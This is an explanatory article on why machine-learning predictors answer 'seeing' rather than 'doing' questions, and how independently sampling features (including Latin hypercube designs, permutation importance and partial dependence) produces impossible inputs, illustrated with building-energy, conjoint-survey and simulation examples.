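# Why machine-learning predictors fail at what-if questions when inputs are sampled independently

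## Predicting, intervening and asking what would have happened

A machine-learning predictor, trained on past examples of inputs and outcomes, estimates the outcome for a given set of inputs. People often also change one input, run the model again and take the difference between the two outputs as the effect of the change. For example, a model trained on a few thousand existing buildings might estimate a planned building's yearly energy demand from its floor area, number of storeys, window area, heating system and other features. A designer increases the window area, leaves the other inputs alone and reruns the model. The estimate rises, and the designer concludes that larger windows would increase the building's yearly energy demand by that amount.

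The conclusion may be right, but the model was trained to answer a different question, which is how much energy buildings of a given description use. An accuracy score can't show whether the answer to that question also serves the designer. Chen, Abualdenien and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing Causal Inference in the Energy-Efficient Building Design Process*, treat what-if questions as an ordinary part of design work and warn that changing parameters independently, ignoring the hidden relations between them, biases the results.

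Each column of the spreadsheet is a *feature*, or input. The trained model is the *predictor*, and engineers judge it by its error on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. The *joint distribution* gives the probabilities of combinations of feature values, which the distributions of single features don't provide. For example, someone may know how common each floor area and each number of storeys is without knowing how often a building of 60 square metres has twelve storeys. The *support* is the set of combinations that occur in the data or can occur in the world. A what-if tool that uses *independent sampling* draws each feature from its own range, independently of the others. This ignores the joint distribution, so the tool can produce combinations outside the support, such as buildings that nobody could build.

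### Three kinds of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about data into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. X denotes the feature of interest, Y the outcome and E an average.

The answer to a seeing question is E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases where X happens to equal x. For example, sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. For the designer, the answer is the average demand of existing buildings with windows of a certain size.

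A doing question asks for E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone set X to x in every case. Pearl's example is a shop that considers doubling a price. Past sales do not settle the matter, because earlier price rises happened under other conditions and customers may react differently this time. (He allows one exception, a past doubling under precisely the same market conditions.)

A *counterfactual* question concerns what would have happened in a single case with a known history. For example, what would Joe, who has two years of college and a known salary, earn if he had finished? Pearl writes P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′) for the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome y′. The history changes the answer. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses the equation Y = 3X + U, where U is background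 noise that averages zero. Setting X to 1 throughout the population gives an average Y of 3. But in a case where X was 2 and Y was 6.5, U must have been 0.5, so Y would have been 3.5 if X had been 1.

Knowledge at a higher level answers questions at the levels below it, but knowledge at a lower level does not generally answer questions at the levels above it, a rule *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) restates. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, which trains predictors on examples with known outcomes, at the level of seeing. However, in some circumstances a seeing quantity equals a doing quantity, and any what-if tool that rests on a predictor alone relies on such a circumstance, whether or not its makers have checked for it.

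### Observing a value and setting it

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), describes a toy population in which the rate of heart disease among overweight people differs from the rate if everyone were made overweight. Half the people exercise, and none of them are overweight or have heart disease. Among the rest, a third are overweight and a third have heart disease, independently of each other. Weight has no effect on heart disease in this population.

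If a person is overweight, we can infer that they do not exercise, so their risk of heart disease is 1/3. If someone made everybody overweight without changing their exercise habits, half the people would still exercise and have healthy hearts, and the overall risk would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, the same as before. A predictor with weight as its only feature would be correct to return 1/3 for overweight people and 2/15 for everyone else. But a user who changed the weight value would wrongly conclude that losing weight lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, when it has no effect.

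Hardt and Recht reverse the dependence in a second population. A third of the people are overweight, half of the overweight people exercise, and no one else does. Exercise still prevents heart disease. Here the risk of heart disease among overweight people is 1/6, and the risk after making everyone overweight is also 1/6. Whether the two risks match therefore depends on which variable responds to which, and a table of data does not record that. Pearl (2009) similarly notes in *Causal inference in statistics* that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show whether curing a symptom would cure the disease.

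### Causal graphs

The missing information can go into a *causal graph*, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. Hardt and Recht compare such a model to a computer program that generates the population line by line. The do-operator replaces the line that computes X with the constant x and leaves every other line alone. On the graph, this erases the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. Pearl stresses that most of an analyst's assumptions are in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while a drawn one only allows for it.

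A related variable's effect on a what-if answer depends on its place in the graph. A *confounder* is a common cause of the changed feature and the outcome, as exercise was for weight and heart disease. In a construction example from Chen and colleagues, floor area affects both a building's structural strength and its energy efficiency, so a designer who ignores area might try to save energy by altering the structure. A *mediator* lies between the changed feature and the outcome and passes the effect along. Hardt and Recht discuss Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, where, on one plausible reading, an applicant's gender influenced their choice of department, which in turn influenced their chance of admission.

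A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. In another example from Chen and colleagues, running costs depend on both a building's area and its occupancy. Among buildings with equal running costs, the larger ones tend to hold fewer people, even if area and occupancy are unrelated across all buildings.

Comparing cases within each level of a confounder helps to remove a false association. Doing the same with a mediator removes part of the real effect, and doing it with a collider creates a false association. Telling these roles apart requires a judgement about causes from outside the data. Epidemiologists long tried to define a confounder statistically, as a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome, but Pearl objects that a mediator also fits this definition.

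### What training optimises

Training involves no such judgement. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write its target as an expected error,

R[f] = E[c(Y, f(X))],

where f is the model, X now stands for the whole list of features, c is a penalty for a wrong output, and the average runs over the joint distribution that generated the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so a standard procedure is to minimise the average penalty over the recorded cases instead. With the squared error as penalty, the target splits in two:

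E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²].

The model affects only the last term, which vanishes when f(x) = E[Y | X = x]. The ideal predictor is therefore the conditional expectation, as Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues explain in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), and this is the exact answer to the seeing question. The formula contains no do-operator, and more data or a better-fitting network will bring the model closer to E[Y | X] but not necessarily to any other quantity. Pearl extends the point to every choice of penalty, arguing that a system stays at the level of seeing if it optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside them.

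Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the consequence with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a physical trait, so both are equally useful for predicting it. But gene A is a cause of the trait, so knocking it out reduces the trait, while knocking out gene B, which only shares a cause with the trait, doesn't affect the trait.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) had already drawn a similar distinction in statistics, between explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling, which uses them to predict new observations. Both may run the same regression on the same observational data, but explanatory modelling relies on a theory about causes to interpret the result causally, which predictive modelling does not need. Shmueli also splits the expected squared error of a prediction into noise that no model can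 remove, the square of the model's bias, and the variance that comes from estimating the model on a finite sample. Explanatory modellers mainly try to keep bias low. Predictive modellers minimise bias and variance together, so they will accept a model they know to be wrong if it varies less from sample to sample.

Predictive modellers choose features by how strongly they are associated with the outcome, how good the data are and whether they will be available when the prediction is due. They need not ask what causal role each feature plays. In an example from *To Explain or to Predict?*, barrel characteristics help to explain a wine's quality but are of no use in a forecast made while the grapes are on the vine. R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for, measures only association, so a high value is not evidence of causation.

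### Independent rows, dependent columns

The theory behind these error averages assumes that the data are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), a phrase that is easily misunderstood. Chen and colleagues, who rightly warn about changing inputs one at a time, attribute part of the problem to this assumption. They write that machine-learning methods often assume by default that the input parameters are independent, or even i.i.d., so that the value of one should not depend on the values of others.

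The independence assumption applies to whole observations, which are the rows of the designer's spreadsheet. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state it, each pair of inputs and output is a separate draw from the same joint distribution. The features within a row may be strongly dependent on one another, and linear regression, decision trees and neural networks are routinely trained on such data. (A few methods, such as the naive Bayes classifier, do assume that features are independent within each class.) *To Explain or to Predict?* quotes a forecasting textbook by Makridakis, Wheelwright and Hyndman, which says that correlation among the inputs does not affect a model's ability to predict, but is a problem for anyone trying to isolate the contribution of one input. This problem affects the designer, who wants to isolate one contribution.

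Data violate the i.i.d. assumption when rows depend on one another, as forty variants of one building do. An intervention can break the "identically distributed" part of the assumption, because buildings whose windows a designer has enlarged may not follow the distribution behind the training data. The model's test error measures its accuracy only on that training distribution. Independence between columns is a separate assumption, which a person makes later by varying one input as though it were unrelated to the others.

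### When a predictor's answer can be read causally

Freiesleben and colleagues hold that supervised models generally do not answer causal questions, but they list three situations in which such models can help.

In the simplest case, the features are causally independent of one another and do cause the outcome. Changing one cell and leaving the rest alone then matches what would happen in the world. This also requires that no unmeasured variable influence both a feature and the outcome, as a derivation by Pearl shows. Suppose that Y = g(X, U), where U is everything else that affects Y. Then E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of g(x, U) over the whole population, while E[Y | X = x] is the average of g(x, U) over only the cases where X equals x. The two averages are equal if U is independent of X, but they generally differ if a hidden common cause makes U and X dependent. Simulator data come close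 to meeting these conditions when an engineer has drawn the simulator's inputs independently.

Features that depend on one another need not be fatal, provided that the measured ones suffice to remove the confounding. The usual test is the *back-door criterion*. A back-door path connects X to Y and begins with an arrow into X. If a set of variables Z blocks every such path and contains no effect of X, analysts can use *back-door adjustment*:

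E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ<sub>z</sub> E[Y | X = x, Z = z] P(Z = z).

Ordinary conditioning would weight each term by P(Z = z | X = x), the frequency of z among cases with X = x. Adjustment weights it by the frequency of z in the whole population, because setting X from outside does not change Z. A common tool, *partial dependence*, does the same calculation with a trained model. It gives every case the same value of X, keeps the recorded values of the other features and averages the predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues, crediting Zhao and Hastie, point out that the result is a causal effect if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion and the model predicts the conditional expectation optimally. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the first has little to do with the model's accuracy.

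The remaining situation calls for training data that includes records of deliberate interventions as well as passive observations. With such data, a method such as invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a predictor that works across several environments, can yield a model that stays accurate when people intervene. Its response to a changed input then describes a real effect. For the designer, this would mean data from buildings whose owners had altered the windows.

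Back-door adjustment also needs data for every combination of treatment and confounder values it averages over, and Hardt and Recht's first population lacks one of them. Exercise is the only confounder there, so a model with both weight and exercise as features should recover the true risk of 1/6 under do(overweight) if it can estimate the risk for overweight people who exercise, but the population contains none. A predictor that returned 1/3 for this combination would fit every recorded case as well as one that returned 0, and its partial dependence would give a risk of 1/3.

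## How independent sampling produces impossible inputs

Independent sampling produces many combinations of feature values that are absent from the data, such as Hardt and Recht's overweight exercisers. It generally produces more such combinations when the features depend more strongly on each other.

### The product of the marginals

The *marginal distribution* of a feature gives the probabilities of its values regardless of the other features. To get it from the joint distribution, add up the probabilities of all the combinations that contain a given value. Many joint distributions share the same marginals, and independent sampling picks one of them, the product

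q(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>d</sub>) = p<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) × … × p<sub>d</sub>(x<sub>d</sub>),

where p<sub>j</sub> is the marginal distribution of feature j. The product equals the true joint distribution only if the features are independent.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives an example with two features: whether a sea turtle is male and whether it is bearing eggs. A male turtle cannot bear eggs. If half the turtles are male and 20% are bearing eggs, independent sampling preserves both rates but makes 10% of the sampled turtles egg-bearing males (0.5 × 0.2). It also lowers the share of females with eggs from 20% to 10% of all turtles and raises the share of females without eggs from 30% to 40%.

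Independent sampling can combine any value of one feature with any value of the others. With two numerical features, the samples spread across the full rectangle defined by their ranges, even if real cases occupy only a thin strip of it.

In *Latin hypercube sampling with inequality constraints*, Petelet, Iooss and colleagues (2009) distinguish statistical dependence, such as correlation, from physical dependence, where a formula or an inequality links the variables. For example, an object that sits inside another must have the smaller radius. They measure the severity of such a constraint by the share it forbids of the rectangle formed by the two input ranges. With an inner radius between 0 and 1 and an outer radius between 0 and 2, the share is 25%. It rises to 45.5% if the outer radius only goes up to 1.1. If the two radii are drawn independently and uniformly, this share is also the probability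 of an impossible pair.

Independent sampling produces a far larger share of impossible inputs when the chain of constraints is longer. Petelet and colleagues work on welding simulations, which need material properties that fall as the temperature rises. If someone independently drew values for such a property at ten temperatures from the same range, on average only one set of ten in 10! = 3,628,800 would be in the right order.

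### Sampling a simulator

Independent sampling occurs at two points, one of them before the model exists. Engineering simulators can take hours per run, so engineers run them on a limited number of input combinations and use the results to train a *surrogate*, a fast model that imitates the simulator. According to Pan, Mason and Matar (2021), in *Data-Centric Engineering*, engineers generally choose the training runs using a sampling scheme they generate in advance.

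The simplest scheme is a grid, which runs every combination of a few levels of each input. This soon becomes impractical, since five levels of ten inputs need 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 runs. Monte Carlo sampling draws each input at random and works with any number of runs, but it leaves large gaps in some places and near-duplicates in others.

McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a reprint of a 1979 paper, proposed a compromise called *Latin hypercube sampling*. For N runs, it works as follows:

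1. Divide the range of each input into N intervals of equal probability.
2. Draw one value at random from each interval.
3. Shuffle each input's list of values separately. The first value of every list makes up run 1, the second run 2, and so on.

As a formula, the value of input j in run i is

x<sub>ij</sub> = F<sub>j</sub><sup>−1</sup>((π<sub>j</sub>(i) − u<sub>ij</sub>) / N),

where π<sub>j</sub> is a random ordering of the numbers 1 to N, u<sub>ij</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1, and F<sub>j</sub><sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a value of the input. (For a uniform input, it just stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the input's range.)

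The N runs cover the range of every input evenly, however many inputs there are. McKay and colleagues proved that the estimate of the average output is at least as precise as one from random sampling if the output only rises or only falls with each input. They also tried the method on a simulator of a bursting water pipe, with four inputs and 16 runs. Over 50 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimated average pressure was about a quarter of that from random sampling.

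The shuffle in step 3 discards the dependence between inputs. McKay and colleagues considered only independent inputs, for which this does no harm. But Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2024) point out in *Quantization-based LHS for dependent inputs* that the method treats dependent inputs as independent. In their field, hydrology, the parameters that govern soil moisture all depend on the type of soil, so shuffling them can produce a combination of values that matches no soil type.

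### A worked example: area and volume

*Using causal inference to avoid fallouts in data-driven parametric analysis* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists the ranges of the features in a set of simulated office buildings. Gross floor area runs from 1,300 to 36,000 m², volume from 4,400 to 146,000 m³ and floor height from 2.8 to 4.5 m. Volume is floor area times floor height, so the three cannot vary independently. For example, a real building used as a test case has a floor area of 1,956 m² and a floor height of 3.48 m, which gives its volume of 6,807 m³.

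*Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) includes a Latin hypercube with seven runs and three inputs. The table below scales its first two columns to the ranges for area and volume and shows their ratio.

| Run | Area interval | Volume interval | Floor area (m²) | Volume (m³) | Implied floor height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 19,379 | 82,988 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 24,306 | 12,471 | 0.5 |
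| 3 | 3 | 5 | 14,902 | 94,741 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 9,524 | 139,345 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3,174 | 35,127 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 35,028 | 113,857 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 29,268 | 51,836 | 1.8 |

Each column contains exactly one value from each seventh of its range, as intended. But only runs 1 and 6 have a floor height between 2.8 and 4.5 m, and the ceilings in run 2 would be at knee height.

Two out of seven is slightly lucky. If A is the area and V the volume, a pair is possible when 2.8A ≤ V ≤ 4.5A, which is a wedge inside the rectangle of all pairs. The rectangle measures 34,700 × 141,600 ≈ 4.91 billion in these units. The part of the wedge that falls within it measures

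∫ [min(4.5A, 146,000) − max(2.8A, 4,400)] dA ≈ 1.07 billion,

with A running from 1,300 to 36,000. With uniform draws, the share of possible pairs is therefore 1.07/4.91, or about 22%. Another 34% of pairs imply floors lower than 2.8 m, and 44% imply floors higher than 4.5 m. The extremes are 12 cm and 112 m.

The 22% applies to plain random draws and, on average, to Latin hypercubes, because a single run of a Latin hypercube has the same distribution as a single random draw. Out of 1,000 simulator runs, about 780 would model buildings that cannot exist. If floor height were a third input, also drawn independently, practically no run would satisfy the equation relating the three.

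An engineer can avoid the problem here by drawing area and floor height and letting the simulator compute the volume. Statisticians have developed dependent sampling methods for inputs that a formula cannot separate so neatly. The usual improvements to Latin hypercubes do not help, because they are designed to remove the correlation that realistic inputs need. Deng and colleagues treat correlation between columns as a defect, because it leaves parts of the input space unexplored, and describe designs that minimise it. The two columns in the table have a rank correlation of exactly zero, which is ideal by that standard.

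### Querying a model trained on real data

Independent sampling can also happen after training, when someone queries a predictor trained on real records whose features depend on each other. A what-if tool with a slider for each feature does this if it lets the user move every slider freely. Several standard methods for measuring a feature's importance to a model also do this. The measure built into random forests, for example, shuffles one column of the data and records how much accuracy the model loses.

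In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) criticise methods that rely on inputs combining the features of different people. Some of these inputs are only unlikely, such as one that gives the youngest defendant in a set of court records the longest list of prior arrests. Others are physically impossible, such as a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than their diastolic. Others are contradictory, such as a person who finished school before being born, or who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County.

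Partial dependence preserves more of the relationships between features than fully independent sampling does, because it separates only the feature under study from the rest. It samples from p(x<sub>j</sub>) × p(all other features), which can still produce impossible inputs. For example, if the test building's floor area stays at 1,956 m² while its volume varies across the whole range, only volumes between 5,477 and 8,802 m³ give a permissible floor height. Those volumes make up 2.3% of the range.

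A surrogate is trained on the kind of impossible combination that independent sampling produces, because the simulator calculated an output for each one, though that output may be meaningless. A predictor trained on records has no recorded outcomes for such combinations, so its predictions for them depend on how its type of model extrapolates.

### Correlated features

Correlation forbids no combination outright, but it makes some so rare that a training set will not contain them. Suppose that two features, x and y, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. Height and arm length might come close to this. The smallest region that holds 99% of real pairs is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal,

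(x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19 ≤ 9.21.

To see how independent draws compare, replace x and y with a scaled sum, S = (x + y)/√2, and a scaled difference, D = (x − y)/√2. The condition becomes

S²/1.9 + D²/0.1 ≤ 9.21.

Among real pairs, S has variance 1.9 and D has variance only 0.1, because the two features rarely differ by much. Among independent draws, both variances are 1, so the sum has about half its real variance and the difference has ten times its real variance. Points inside the ellipse have D between about −0.96 and 0.96, but D falls in that range for only about two-thirds of independent draws. Numerical integration over the exact region puts 35.2% of independent draws outside the ellipse, compared with 1% of real pairs.

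The problem gets worse with more features. With five such pairs, each independent of the others, an independent draw falls inside all five ellipses with probability 0.648<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.11. About 89% of draws therefore fall outside at least one ellipse, compared with only 5% of real cases (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>). A dataset with ten features and a few strong correlations is not unusual, so a tool that samples features independently may make most of its queries in regions with almost no training data.

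### Why checking each range does not help

A common safeguard, rejecting any value outside the range of the training data, does not catch independently sampled inputs, because each value is drawn from within that range. The check would reject a building with 40 storeys if the tallest in the data has ten, but every independent draw passes. Even comparing each feature's full histogram with the training data cannot detect independent sampling from the real marginals, because the product of the marginals has the same marginals as the joint distribution.

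In the correlated example, neither value in the pair (1.5, −1.5) is unusual on its own. For each feature, about 13% of real cases are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. But the combination puts D at 2.1, almost seven times its standard deviation in the real data, and only about one real pair in six billion is at least as far from the center, as measured by the ellipse.

Chen, Sun and colleagues define extrapolation as prediction outside the *convex hull* of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. To rule it out, however, they check that each feature of their test building lies within its training range. That is a weaker test. The possible pairs of area and volume form a convex wedge, so the hull of any set of real buildings must fit inside it and can cover at most 22% of the rectangle. A range check accepts the other 78% as well.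 (Their test building does lie inside the wedge, as its floor height shows.)

Checking pairs of features would catch the impossible floor heights, but it can miss constraints that involve three features at once. In an example from Mase and colleagues, three yes-or-no features can take seven of the eight combinations of values, but never (1, 1, 0). Each pair of values in that combination still occurs in the data with a different third value. If the seven possible combinations are equally common, each value in (1, 1, 0) has a marginal probability of 3/7, and independent sampling produces the impossible combination in (3/7)³, or about 8%, of draws.

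### Independent sampling as a randomised experiment

The independence that creates impossible inputs is also very useful for finding causes. If an engineer draws all of a simulator's inputs independently, nothing confounds them, so comparing average outputs gives an input's effect in the simulator without any adjustment. This design is a randomised *factorial experiment*, which varies several factors at once. Avoiding confounding is also a good reason to want uncorrelated columns in a Latin hypercube.

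Social scientists run the same kind of experiment on people. In a *conjoint* survey, respondents usually see two hypothetical profiles, for instance of political candidates, and choose the one they prefer. The researchers pick each profile's attributes at random. They then estimate the *average marginal component effect*, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. In symbols, it is

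Σ<sub>a</sub> [Y(ℓ, a) − Y(ℓ<sub>0</sub>, a)] π(a),

where ℓ and ℓ<sub>0</sub> are the two levels of the attribute, a runs over the combinations of all other attributes, Y is the probability that respondents choose the profile, and π(a) is the probability of the combination a. If the researchers draw the attributes independently, the difference between the observed choice rates at ℓ and ℓ<sub>0</sub> estimates this quantity. Two further assumptions are that earlier choices don't affect later ones and that the order of the profiles on the page doesn't matter.

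In such a survey, the unusual profiles are necessary. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai used an anti-abortion organisation's scorecard and could classify only one of 296 Republican legislators as pro-choice. With so little variation, election results can hardly show whether voters respond to a Republican's party or to the abortion position that almost always accompanies it. A survey can present a pro-choice Republican and record what people choose.

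Independent sampling works in a survey experiment because respondents can react to a profile that hardly exists in reality, just as a simulator can model a building that nobody has built. A predictor trained on election records cannot supply the missing observations. Giving it thousands of independently drawn candidates is not the same experiment, because each prediction is an extrapolation from records in which party and position went together.

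### Which profiles the average counts

An attribute's effect may depend on the other attributes, so even a genuine experiment has to average over their combinations, with π(a) setting the weight of each. Most conjoint studies choose every level of an attribute with equal probability, which gives all profiles the same weight. De la Cuesta and colleagues found this uniform design in 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed from political science journals between 2014 and 2018. The 2014 paper that introduced the average marginal component effect recommended it as a default unless researchers had a strong reason to prefer another distribution.

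The choice of weights makes no difference if the effect is the same for every profile, but otherwise it can matter a great deal. Suppose an attribute raises a candidate's support by 6 percentage points when combined with one policy position and lowers it by 6 points when combined with the other. Uniform weights give an average effect of zero. If nine in ten real candidates hold the first position, the average effect among them is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8 points.

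Something similar seems to have happened in a survey by Ono and Burden on whether voters discriminate against women. Each of its 1,583 respondents judged ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. Under uniform weights, two-thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with about 1% of actual Republican legislators. Ono and Burden found that being a woman lowered support for presidential candidates by 2.42 points but barely changed it for congressional candidates (−0.09 points, 95% confidence interval −1.71 to 1.48).

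De la Cuesta and colleagues recalculated the effects using the characteristics of members of the 115th Congress. The effect of being a woman was −1.98 points (−3.54 to −0.42) for congressional candidates who resembled the Republican members and +5.69 points (4.13 to 7.25) for those who resembled the Democratic members. The near-zero estimate had hidden these opposite effects. Party alone explained less than a fifth of the gap between the uniform and Democratic estimates, and the rest came from many attributes that each contributed a little. The presidential results barely changed because gender interacted little with the other attributes in that case.

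These figures deserve some caution because they come from simulated surveys, which de la Cuesta and colleagues generated from a regression fitted to the original answers, rather than from a new survey with realistic profiles. A direct reanalysis of those answers gave an effect in the same direction, 6.17 points for the Democratic profiles, but it was less precise. For congressional and presidential candidates together, it gave −2.87 points with the Republican distribution (−6.39 to 0.63) and 2.84 points with the Democratic one (−0.20 to 5.87), and both intervals include zero. Reweighting cannot make up for the small number of realistic profiles in the original survey.

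Researchers often exclude impossible combinations, such as a doctor without a college degree, but the remaining profiles can still be far from typical. There also isn't always a real population to copy. In a survey on party loyalty, for example, Peterson varied how much respondents learned about each candidate. De la Cuesta and colleagues estimate that the effect of sharing a respondent's party was about 62 points if respondents saw each of the other attributes 20% of the time, and about 38 points if they saw each 80% of the time. Neither figure is correct in general, so a researcher has to say which setting is of interest. A researcher may also have good reason to include unrealistic profiles, for example when studying tax proposals that no legislature would pass.

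Uniform sampling departs from reality in two ways, since it changes how common each value is and also discards the dependence between attributes. For averages, the first can be the more serious. Suppose that the effect of one attribute depends on each of the others separately, so that it has the form

τ(a) = β + Σ<sub>k</sub> γ<sub>k</sub>(a<sub>k</sub>),

where β is a constant and γ<sub>k</sub> is the adjustment for attribute k. Its average is β plus the average of each γ<sub>k</sub>, which depends only on the marginal distribution of attribute k. Researchers can then draw every attribute independently from its real marginal and still get the right average effect, even though some of the profiles are absurd. This fails if three or more attributes interact, for example if the effect of gender depends on a particular combination of party and abortion position.

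In the gender survey, de la Cuesta and colleagues added interactions between gender, party and each of four policy positions, and the estimates hardly changed. Most of the error there apparently came from the uniform weights, and little from sampling the attributes independently. But this applies only to averages, and a user who asks about one drawn case, such as run 5 in the table, still gets an answer about a building with floors 11 metres high.

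## What a trained model returns for inputs unlike its data

A predictor returns a number for any input in the right format, even a building with floors 11 metres high. Training compares the model's outputs with recorded outcomes, but only at the recorded inputs, and a test set adds more cases from the same source. If two models return the same outputs for all of those inputs, they have the same training and test errors, however much their outputs differ elsewhere. The data therefore can't determine what a model returns outside their support; that depends mostly on the type of model.

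### Linear models, trees and neural networks

Suppose two features, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, run from 0 to 1 and are nearly equal in every recorded case, and the outcome equals x<sub>1</sub>. If a user asks for the prediction at x<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, which is far from any recorded case, the correct answer is 0.9.

A linear model predicts a weighted sum of the features and extends the same plane in every direction. For an input with x<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, it returns 0.9 if it gives x<sub>1</sub> a weight of 1 and x<sub>2</sub> a weight of 0. Swapping the weights would change the prediction to 0.1 but fit the recorded cases almost as well, because the two features are nearly equal in those cases. The model can distinguish the features' weights only from the small differences between x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, so the estimates are imprecise.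 At a correlation of 0.9, their standard errors are about 2.3 times as large as with uncorrelated features.

A decision tree repeatedly splits the training cases at a threshold on one feature, and the final groups are called leaves. It predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the leaf where the query lands. If a tree's only split is at x<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, the query lands among the high cases and the tree returns about 0.75. A split at x<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 fits the recorded cases about equally well, but the query then lands among the low cases and the tree returns about 0.25. A random forest averages many trees grown on random samples of the data, so its answer falls in between. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, found the same pattern in forests with many splits. The leaf that covers an empty corner extends there from one end of the data, and the tree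 returns a local average from that end.

A query beyond a feature's recorded range falls into an outermost leaf. The prediction then stays at the value learned at the edge of the data, as Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) point out in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*. A forest also can't predict an outcome higher than the highest in its training data.

Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Training positions the creases to fit the data. As *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains, the network has no examples beyond the data from which to learn more creases, so the outermost pieces extend indefinitely. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a two-layer network approaches a straight line in every direction away from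 the origin, under idealised conditions that include infinite width. In their experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines fitted the outputs outside the training range with an R² above 0.99. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

Xu and colleagues also proved that a network can recover a linear function everywhere, given enough data that cover every direction. Missing combinations of features can violate this condition, as in their example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

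More data of the same kind does little to help. *TabularMath* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5, a network pre-trained to make predictions from tables, on tables built from maths problems. As the number of training rows increased from 32 to 2,048, accuracy on randomly chosen test rows rose from 16% to 62%. On test rows outside the training range, accuracy started at 3%, peaked at 10.5% with 512 training rows and ended at 8.2%. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the TabPFN developers' report on a later version, models of this type have recently overtaken boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, as the best predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks.

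### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Two common tools for interpreting models rely on predictions of this kind. One is the shuffling measure from the previous section, called *permutation importance*, which equals the increase in error:

VI<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> [L(y<sub>i</sub>, f(x̃<sub>i</sub>)) − L(y<sub>i</sub>, f(x<sub>i</sub>))].

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the list of features for case i, x̃<sub>i</sub> is the same list with a shuffled value of feature j, y<sub>i</sub> is the recorded outcome, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Dividing the sum by the number of cases gives the average increase. The other is partial dependence, which for n cases is

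PD<sub>j</sub>(x) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> f(x, x<sub>i,−j</sub>),

where x<sub>i,−j</sub> stands for the recorded values of the other features.

Both formulas can produce impossible inputs. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from astronomy, where analysts shuffle an image's density without changing the size, width and length they calculated it from.

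### A simulation with known answers

Hooker and Mentch tested these tools on simulated data with a known formula:

y = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>4</sub> + x<sub>5</sub> + 0x<sub>6</sub> + 0.5x<sub>7</sub> + 0.8x<sub>8</sub> + 1.2x<sub>9</sub> + 1.5x<sub>10</sub> + noise.

Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent, except that in one version x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> had a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression, ranked the features by permutation importance, and repeated the procedure 50 times.

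All three models ranked the features correctly when the features were independent. When x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> were correlated, the linear regression still gave the correct ranking, but the forest and the network ranked those two above x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub> and x<sub>5</sub>, which have the same coefficient, and often above x<sub>9</sub>, which has a larger one.

In a linear model, shuffling feature j changes a prediction by the coefficient β<sub>j</sub> times the difference between two unrelated values of the feature. With squared error, the average importance per case is therefore 2β<sub>j</sub>² times the variance of the feature, or β<sub>j</sub>²/6 for these uniform features, and does not depend on the correlation.

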